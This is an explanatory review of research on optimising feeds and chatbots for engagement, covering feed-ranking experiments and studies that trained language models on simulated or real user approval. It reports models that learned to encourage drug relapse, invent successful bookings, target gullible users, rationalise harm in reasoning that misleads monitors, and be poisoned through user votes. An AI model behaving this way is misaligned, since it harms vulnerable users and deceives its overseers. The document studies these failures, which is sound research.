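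The team reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. Compared with the most recent tweets, those chosen by the ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological list (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so it raised engagement while serving users' stated wishes worse on politics.

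Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A chatbot company that replaced quick clicks with considered ratings might likewise find that many users still prefer to be told they are right.

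The choice of reaction also matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared values such as caring and tradition, as held by 715 American users, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified were slightly opposed to users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. This mismatch was larger for Democrats, and when the study was repeated, the amplified values slightly matched those of Republicans.

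Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people reposted or favourited fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted favourite. Epstein and colleagues suggest that angry replies bring people more posts that anger them, which then draw more replies. They have not tested this causally, and their records of individual reactions came from only 149 people. Chatbots could carry the same hazard, though, since a user who is arguing with a chatbot also sends more messages.

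### Whether feeds changed people's politics

Much of the public worry was about "affective polarisation", meaning hostility towards people who support the other party. During the 2020 US election, academics tested whether feed ranking on Facebook and Instagram increased it. Meta cooperated but had no power to block the results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

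*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36%, against 54% in the control group. After up to three months, they found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. One reason may be that political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports similarly modest results from experiments with slanted video recommendations on a YouTube-style site.

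Later experiments targeted particular kinds of post and did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, they moved these posts down the feeds of some of their 1,256 participants and added more of them to the feeds of others. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used the site.

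*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials. The researchers gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some alternatives favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and another added news from credible outlets. Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by about 20 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by about 20 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the team found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

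These findings can be reconciled. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter of that size. The two reranking teams tested feeds of their own design, so they showed that content can shift people's feelings but did not measure how much the companies' own ranking had already done so.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective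 polarisation.

The difference probably arose because people had begun to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm promoted, and kept following them after it was turned off. This may also help to explain the null results at Meta, where the experiments removed an influence that had already been acting on users. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Similarly, if an AI company turns off a chatbot's personalisation for a month and sees no change in its users, the personalisation may still have changed them earlier.

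### The case that chatbots are repeating the pattern

Miranda Bogen worked on AI policy at Meta before she became head of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay for AI policy researcher Helen Toner's newsletter, she argues that companies sold personalised feeds and advertisements as "relevant" and "helpful", and that manipulation and discrimination followed. She thinks AI memory is beginning to repeat this pattern with more intimate data. Someone may use one assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget, which gives one company information that people used to keep in separate places.

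Her argument rests mainly on incentives. AI companies need a lot of money for computing, and their models are similar enough that customers can easily switch. Users find it harder to leave an assistant that has information about them, so companies have a reason to collect personal data even if they never sell advertisements. She expects companies that have this data to face pressure to use it to influence what people buy, whom they support politically and how long they stay. She quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute AI2, who warned that "a rapid and personalized feedback loop" to a company-owned system invites "dystopian outcomes".

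Bogen also doubts that outsiders could detect the damage. Safety tests usually examine a model on its own, but these risks come from the model combined with what it has stored about a person. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising, on privacy grounds that the researchers and regulators disputed. Users may not be able to protect themselves either. When Bogen's team tested memory controls, some systems kept memories after confirming they had been deleted. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not.

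She writes that video recommendations led people towards ever more extreme ideas, but *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a 2026 review of radicalisation research, describes YouTube's role as contested. Some evidence suggests that the site began to steer people away from extreme content after changes around 2019. Milli and colleagues also cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Her point about incentives does not depend on this history, because it concerns what companies stand to gain. The results from X do complicate it, because if less divisive ranking can increase use, a company's commercial interest does not always require harmful ranking.

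### How far the comparison carries

A feed can only select from existing posts. To show people more hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so it can match that person's hopes or suspicions far more closely. It can also phrase a correction in terms the person will accept, while a feed can show a correction only if somebody has posted one.

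Feed recommenders also have to infer why people react. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. A recommender with only click data can't distinguish them. A chatbot's user, however, may say that they are lonely or think their partner is lying. Targeting a small gameable minority is worthwhile only when the cues are very informative. Private disclosures are much more informative than clicks, so experience with feeds probably understates the risk of such targeting.

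Evidence from social media may overstate the risk that AI systems will stoke political anger. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents are especially likely to be shared, which gives people who want an audience a reason to write more of them. A private chat has no competing authors and no audience. The more obvious danger there is that the AI will agree with the user, and privacy makes this worse because no friend or stranger sees the bad advice and objects. Privacy also makes independent research harder. The teams that studied X could copy public posts with a browser extension, whereas a similar study of chatbots would need people to hand over their conversations.

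Chatbots have one source of correction that feeds lack, because users can check some results, such as whether a program runs. The comparison with feeds therefore fits best where users want company, reassurance or an opinion.

The finding about measurement applies most readily to chatbots. Twitter's ranking learned from an enormous number of real reactions and still chose political posts that people wanted less, so a chatbot company has no reason to assume that more feedback alone will close the gap between what users react to and what they want. The effect sizes do not apply to chatbots. A shift of two degrees after a week of rearranged posts cannot be used to estimate the effect of a month of private conversation, and the null results from Facebook do not show that chatbots are harmless. These field experiments measured how feeds affected people. None tested for user tampering, in which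 a ranking system learns to change people because doing so raises its score.

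## Training experiments with simulated users

Testing a chatbot for this behaviour would mean rewarding it for the reactions of people it might manipulate, which would be expensive and possibly unethical with real people. Researchers have instead used simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether a chatbot with ordinary safety training would learn to manipulate such users if their approval were its reward. The conference version, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), adds further checks. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. It has eight billion weights, which was small even then, and it is far weaker than the assistants of late 2026.

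### The training cycle

The team had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write about 130,000 opening situations, such as a message from an IT manager who keeps failing to give up smoking. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users in situations it has not met before.
2. A second model, told to take the user's point of view, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
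4. Training makes the first group's replies more likely and the second group's less likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

The fourth step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, a method that can learn from single ratings without comparing two replies to the same prompt. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, who also used KTO, write the loss for each rated reply as

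1 − σ( f × β × (r − z) ).

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference model. z measures the model's overall drift from that reference, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable.

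Williams and colleagues continued training until the average rating stopped rising, then studied the highest-rated version, because a company would probably choose that one. The rater was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used GPT-4o-mini instead in one of the four settings, because Llama's imitation of a user was not realistic enough.

### What the model learned

At first, every simulated user was gameable.

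| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the urge | 4.30 → 8.61 |
| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To invent a successful booking or discourage the user from making one | 2.91 → 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | A risky step that the user took and enjoyed | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the step | 8.35 → 9.50 |
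| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.76 → 9.62 |

These ratings measure the simulated users' approval. The team used GPT-4o-mini to judge harm. Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost every case outside the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues report that the share of harmful behaviour reached 100% in the most harmful therapy topics.

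One simulated user, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose, was nervous about a critic's visit, and the trained model called a small dose of heroin "a great idea". It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much. When a restaurant's reservation system returned an error, the model congratulated the couple on getting their table.

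The lie about the booking would also please a user who isn't gullible, until they arrived at the restaurant, because users in that setting can't see the failed booking attempt. Of the four results, this is the most plausible for AI agents that carry out tasks the user can't observe.

The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. The model's first reply changes what the user does, the simulation makes the harmful choice enjoyable, and the user then gives a higher rating. But these conversations had only two steps. When the team tried conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harm was not significantly greater than in shorter conversations. The experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot would learn to manipulate users slowly over weeks.

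What the model learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another. After training only on advice, it consistently lied about bookings, and its average booking rating rose from 2.91 to 7.68. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly when the team repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

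### Targeting 2% of users

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so the team next mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Gameable users approved only of replies that endorsed the harmful action they were leaning towards, while the others preferred honest help.

The team did not tell the model which users were gameable, but the model could work this out from notes that imitated a chatbot's memory. The notes listed each user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. The team had Claude write traits for gameable users that implied gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, such as believing that its advice is infallible, and traits for the other users that suggested independence.

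After training the model on simulated users, 2% of whom were gameable, the team gave it two almost identical cases. In both, a restaurant owner called Mateo had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, and wanted to control his temper. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the model praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as trusting the chatbot completely, it blamed his "weak and incompetent" staff and family and advised him to shout more often.

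The published ratings show why a company might miss this. The last column of the table below gives the average of the two groups' ratings, weighted by group size.

| Version of the model | Gameable users | Other users | Average with 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

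A company that tested the second version on its whole user base would reject it. The third version looks like a success, because both groups rate it higher than the original and the average rating rises by 0.39 points. Most of that rise comes from ordinary users, who really prefer its replies, and the harm is visible only in the conversations with gameable users.

The gameable users' ratings rose only about half as much in the mixed population as when everyone was gameable. Even so, the team's online post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, says that the amount of harmful behaviour towards these users hardly depended on their share of the population. It suggests that the number of examples from gameable users matters more than their share, much as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data.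 If so, a larger user base would not reduce the problem, because it would supply more of these examples.

Reviewers suggested trying other cues, since a note that someone is gullible nearly identifies them as gameable. In one follow-up, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its original safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another, there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only from how they responded. It often misidentified users, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

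Half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable. When only 2% are, a cue has to be far more informative for a model to pick them out reliably. If a model kept the same error rates with the smaller group, it would mistreat about 13 ordinary users for every gameable one, and the ordinary users' low ratings would discourage the behaviour. The team had already noted that the error rates would probably change with the proportion of gameable users. Targeting of a 2% minority has therefore been shown only for users whose notes came close to labelling them as gameable.

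### Reasoning that justifies the reward

The team also examined how a model trained with 10% gameable users explained its replies. They told it to plan each answer in text hidden from the user. One test concerned Pedro, a methamphetamine user who had been clean for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes on Pedro described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that he needed a small dose to keep his job and that it would validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

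The model rarely admitted harmful intent openly. It almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the facts made this absurd. In one case, according to the background information, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. Training had not included private notes, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications.

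This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because it relies on reading selected examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The instructions also required the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal, because its reasons were vague under gentler instructions. Some of the elaborate justification may therefore come from the instructions.

The pattern matters for companies that monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because a monitor looking for confessions would rarely find one. Howe and Carroll (2025) studied the same Llama model in a follow-up, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They found that motivated reasoning grew during training and increasingly led a small monitoring model to approve answers it had correctly rejected when it saw them without the reasoning.

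### Two attempted fixes

The first attempted fix mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced harm only slightly in some settings and did little in the therapy setting. The examples taught the model to behave well in the situations they covered, but the simulated users kept rewarding it for harmful replies in their conversations.

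The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. According to the online post, the model extrapolated from milder examples. Suppose the filter passes three replies to a smoker: firm advice to quit, neutral sympathy, and a remark that smoking must be a comfort in a stressful job. If users rate the third most highly, training moves the model towards replies like it, and the model may then produce more extreme replies than any it trained on. By the end of training,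 the filter was rejecting almost all therapy conversations. That would be an obvious warning if every user were gameable, but if only 2% were, the rejection rate would rise by only about two percentage points.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, so the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. Instead of reporting the system error, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter passed many of these replies even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. This is presumably because each reply looks like considerate advice on its own.

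Although the filter could not stop the model from learning to write harmful therapy and politics replies, it recognised most of them, so a company might be able to use it to block such replies before they reach users.

### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues evaluated the trained models on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The two sycophancy tests came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The other measures how much the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user claims to have written the piece or gives an opinion of it. The toxicity score is the probability that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

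| Version of the model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

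The model that had learned to lie about bookings scored the same as the original on these tests. The model that targeted 2% of users and the model that encouraged risky actions both scored slightly better. The therapy model with added safety data looked safest, although that data had barely reduced the harm it did to gameable users, so a company that relied on these tests might conclude that its fix had worked.

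The tests missed the problem because they did not include the situations that the models had learned to exploit or any notes marking a user as gameable. The behaviour resembles a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when a particular cue appears. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this behaviour came from ordinary training on approval. In reply to a reader of the online post, the team guessed that adding the character traits that identify gameable users to the tests would make the results much more sycophantic and toxic, but they had not yet tried it.

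Another option is to have a judge model check conversations like those used in training. This worked for the blatant cases in therapy and politics but was less reliable for subtle nudges. It also requires access to the company's training conversations, so outside researchers would need the company's help.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later tested whether competition for approval has similar effects when nobody singles out vulnerable people. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the majority's choice more likely. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned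 to predict the audience's comments on the two messages.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harm. In the text feedback results below, a gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of the contests.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: gain | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
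| Sales: misrepresenting the product | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not say. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

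The changes are mostly small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about 9 to 13 in 1,024, but its sales barely rose, so the added deception is unlikely to have helped much. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama's fell on the same task. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

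The type of simulated audience also affected some kinds of harm. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by personal biographies. The trained models again won more contests. Compared with the untrained models, misrepresentation again rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

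El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result. This is good evidence that persuasiveness learned from simulated customers carries over to real ones. As El and Zou point out, it does not show that training on real customers would produce the same deception, since real customers can look up a product's material and complain when the description is wrong.

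### When a few users change the model for everyone

In the experiments so far, no user set out to change the model. Users who vote with that aim could do more, because in a pooled model their votes affect everyone. Hillel and colleagues found that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes on the replies, could cause lasting changes in what a model told other people. This method made models assert false facts, repeat invented financial news and write insecure code. General ability hardly changed, so a company that checked only for a drop in performance would probably miss the tampering.

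The models learned new false facts, so the common assumption among companies that training on preferences mainly changes tone and style looks wrong. Companies have also often assumed that millions of honest votes would outweigh a few malicious ones, which is harder to judge. In some main tests, the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one person would have at a big company. But Hillel's team cites other research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share, which would make a large number of honest votes a weaker defence. The models in these tests had about seven billion weights, and a company can also filter suspicious votes before training.

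A pooled model can also drift without any attacker if the people who rate it are not a cross-section of the public. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) models people choosing between AI systems on the basis of politics and habit. The appeal of a system to a user is

−α × (distance between their political positions) + ρ, if the user chose it last time.

Here α is the importance of political fit and ρ is the strength of habit. Users' feedback reflects their own positions. Each system moves towards the average feedback it receives, while a second force pulls it back towards a neutral position.

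Sorting can begin with a slight preference. Suppose two systems sit at −0.1 and +0.1 on a political scale, a user sits at +0.5, and α is 1. The user at first picks the nearer system 55% of the time. If habit then adds 1 to that system's appeal, the probability of choosing it again is 77%. Each system can thus end up with a loyal and lopsided group of raters. The study's own experiment found that politically structured feedback can move a model towards the preferences expressed in that feedback. The systems could then move apart while each company truthfully said that its own system reflected its users.

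### How realistic the simulations are

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and harmful actions always feel good afterwards. Their gameable users are also unnaturally consistent, because they never regret a relapse or become suspicious of flattery. *CogManip*, a 2026 test of manipulation in long conversations, warns of the same weakness in its own simulated users, which may not capture real people's changing emotions, irrationality or resistance to manipulation.

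The training signal was also much cleaner than a company's would be. Williams and colleagues could rate every conversation and keep the highest- and lowest-rated ones, whereas Meta's users rarely left hearts. Approval was the only reward in their basic experiments, while Meta also used other scores, so their results show what a model can learn from approval alone. A company that gave approval less weight should see a weaker effect, although Meta also encountered reward hacking when it trained on feedback from live users.

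The team's main reply is that the typical user does not have to behave like the simulated ones, because training can find and exploit even a small minority of users who give approval in ways that encourage harm. This is a good answer to the objection that most people would reject such advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that real preference data somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's views, though it also favoured truthful ones.

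The reply does not settle whether a company's model could recognise the gameable minority. None of the follow-ups tested subtle cues in a population where only 2% of users were gameable, yet a mass-market assistant would probably face both conditions at once. It would also have far more information than two messages, since some users talk to the same assistant for months. The simulations do not show whether that much information would make up for the lack of an obvious label.

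The age and size of the models add further uncertainty. The largest model in the original work was a 2024 model with 27 billion weights. El and Zou used newer models and commercial tasks, Howe and Carroll studied the reasoning more closely, and Hillel's team examined deliberate tampering, but all three studies used models with seven or eight billion weights. A stronger model should be better at inferring from a long conversation which users are gameable. It may also have had more thorough safety training, which could make harmful replies too rare for the reward to reinforce. Within the Gemma family, increasing the size from 2 to 27 billion weights did not prevent the harm, but most people now use much larger systems.

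## What companies found when they trained on live users

A few companies have published results from training models on the reactions of real customers instead of simulated ones. Their live trials measured what the companies hoped to raise, such as hearts, accepted suggestions or return visits, and none measured users' well-being. The trials do show what a model learns from real reactions, and whether real users stop it from cheating.

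### Chai's early experiment

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to keep users talking. The team started with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a small reward model on past conversations, using what the user did next as the label. For example, a reply counted as engaging if the user carried on talking or didn't ask for a different version.

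The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that a reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same. In a thirty-day trial, the team gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or the chatbot with one of three reward models.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
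| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise could mean that 13% of users were still active instead of 10%. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that trains on one measure of engagement may get little improvement in another.

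Explicit ratings were less useful. About 84% of the app's star ratings were the maximum, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The amount of data also mattered, with each tenfold increase in training examples adding about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice the benefit of making the reward model ten times larger. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a rival can't easily buy.

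The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its results section is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot. Some sentences still have the placeholder "X%" instead of a number.

### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Meta's experiment with heart reactions went further than Chai's because it changed the weights of the main model. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the team first checked whether their reward model could predict such a rare event. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, scored the replies with the reward model, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

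Han and colleagues conclude that a company could use the score to block releases that users would like less, provided it also checks helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those checks matter because the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the score may become a worse predictor once a company trains a model to raise it.

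The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live trial | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
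| Refusals of acceptable requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 110 and 128. The paper's margins of error are 1% to 19% for the smaller rise and 19% to 37% for the larger. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, and one enthusiastic person can leave many hearts.

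Helpfulness fell by about 5% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one. The reward model scored helpfulness on its own scale, so these figures show the direction of the change better than its size. Unsafe replies became slightly more common with either weight. The chatbot also refused acceptable requests a little less often, a benefit that fits the earlier finding that users rarely give hearts to refusals.

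The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the original model wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a heart-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity".

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. One heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the heaviest weight said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and the paper gives "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical line. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, both the original and a heart-trained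 model invited an unhappy user to talk, but the original ended by asking what was on their mind, while the heart-trained one ended with a list of resources.

This chatbot hurried users out of conversations, whereas critics of engagement training usually fear one that won't let people leave. Han's team thought this might reduce engagement in the long run. They had chosen hearts partly because users who left more of them were more likely to return, but the model learned when people leave hearts, which isn't the same as learning what makes them come back. Chai's reward for continued conversation would have discouraged farewells, so the kind of cheating depends heavily on which reaction the company picks.

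The paper breaks down the change in hearts by type of use. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people had already been leaving them most often. The paper doesn't break down helpfulness or safety this way, so readers can't tell whether the advice about relationships got worse as it became more popular. It also reports no results for separate groups of users, so its averages would not reveal whether the model had begun to treat a gameable 2% of users differently.

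### More caution with the same goal

Meta's team for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of their model. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging, because the team considered users' reactions too noisy to use as the main reward. After trying several kinds of reaction, they kept only predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these predictions to select training examples.

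The aim was still engagement. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts taken from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high win rate. On prompts from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

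In this case, the mistake did not show up in the training score, but it showed up in a live test because it reduced engagement. A change that harmed users while keeping them on the app would have passed the same test.

*PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications for videos, and its developers decided not to train it on clicks for the time being. They noticed that people click much more when a notification names a celebrity or contains a specific number. A model rewarded for clicks could learn to add such details whether or not they were true of the video. The developers instead use a reward model to choose between drafts, so the system can only send what it would have written anyway.

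### How Cursor Tab learned to stay quiet

Cursor's programming software includes Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or ignores it and keeps working. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers usually react within moments.

Poor code suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer intends to do. According to an outside analysis from 2022, Cursor's competitor GitHub Copilot used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor instead trained its main model not to produce poor suggestions.

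In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. Making no suggestion has a reward of 0, so a suggestion is worthwhile only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could raise this threshold to 50% by changing the rewards to 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

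Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the technical name for the rule by which a system chooses its actions, which here is the model itself. The method lets the model vary its actions, records the rewards, and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. In symbols, if π(action) is the probability that the model gives to an action, then

gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log π(action) ].

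A gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights to increase a quantity fastest. The right-hand side is useful because Cursor can estimate it from its records, using the model's probabilities and the rewards determined by programmers' key presses.

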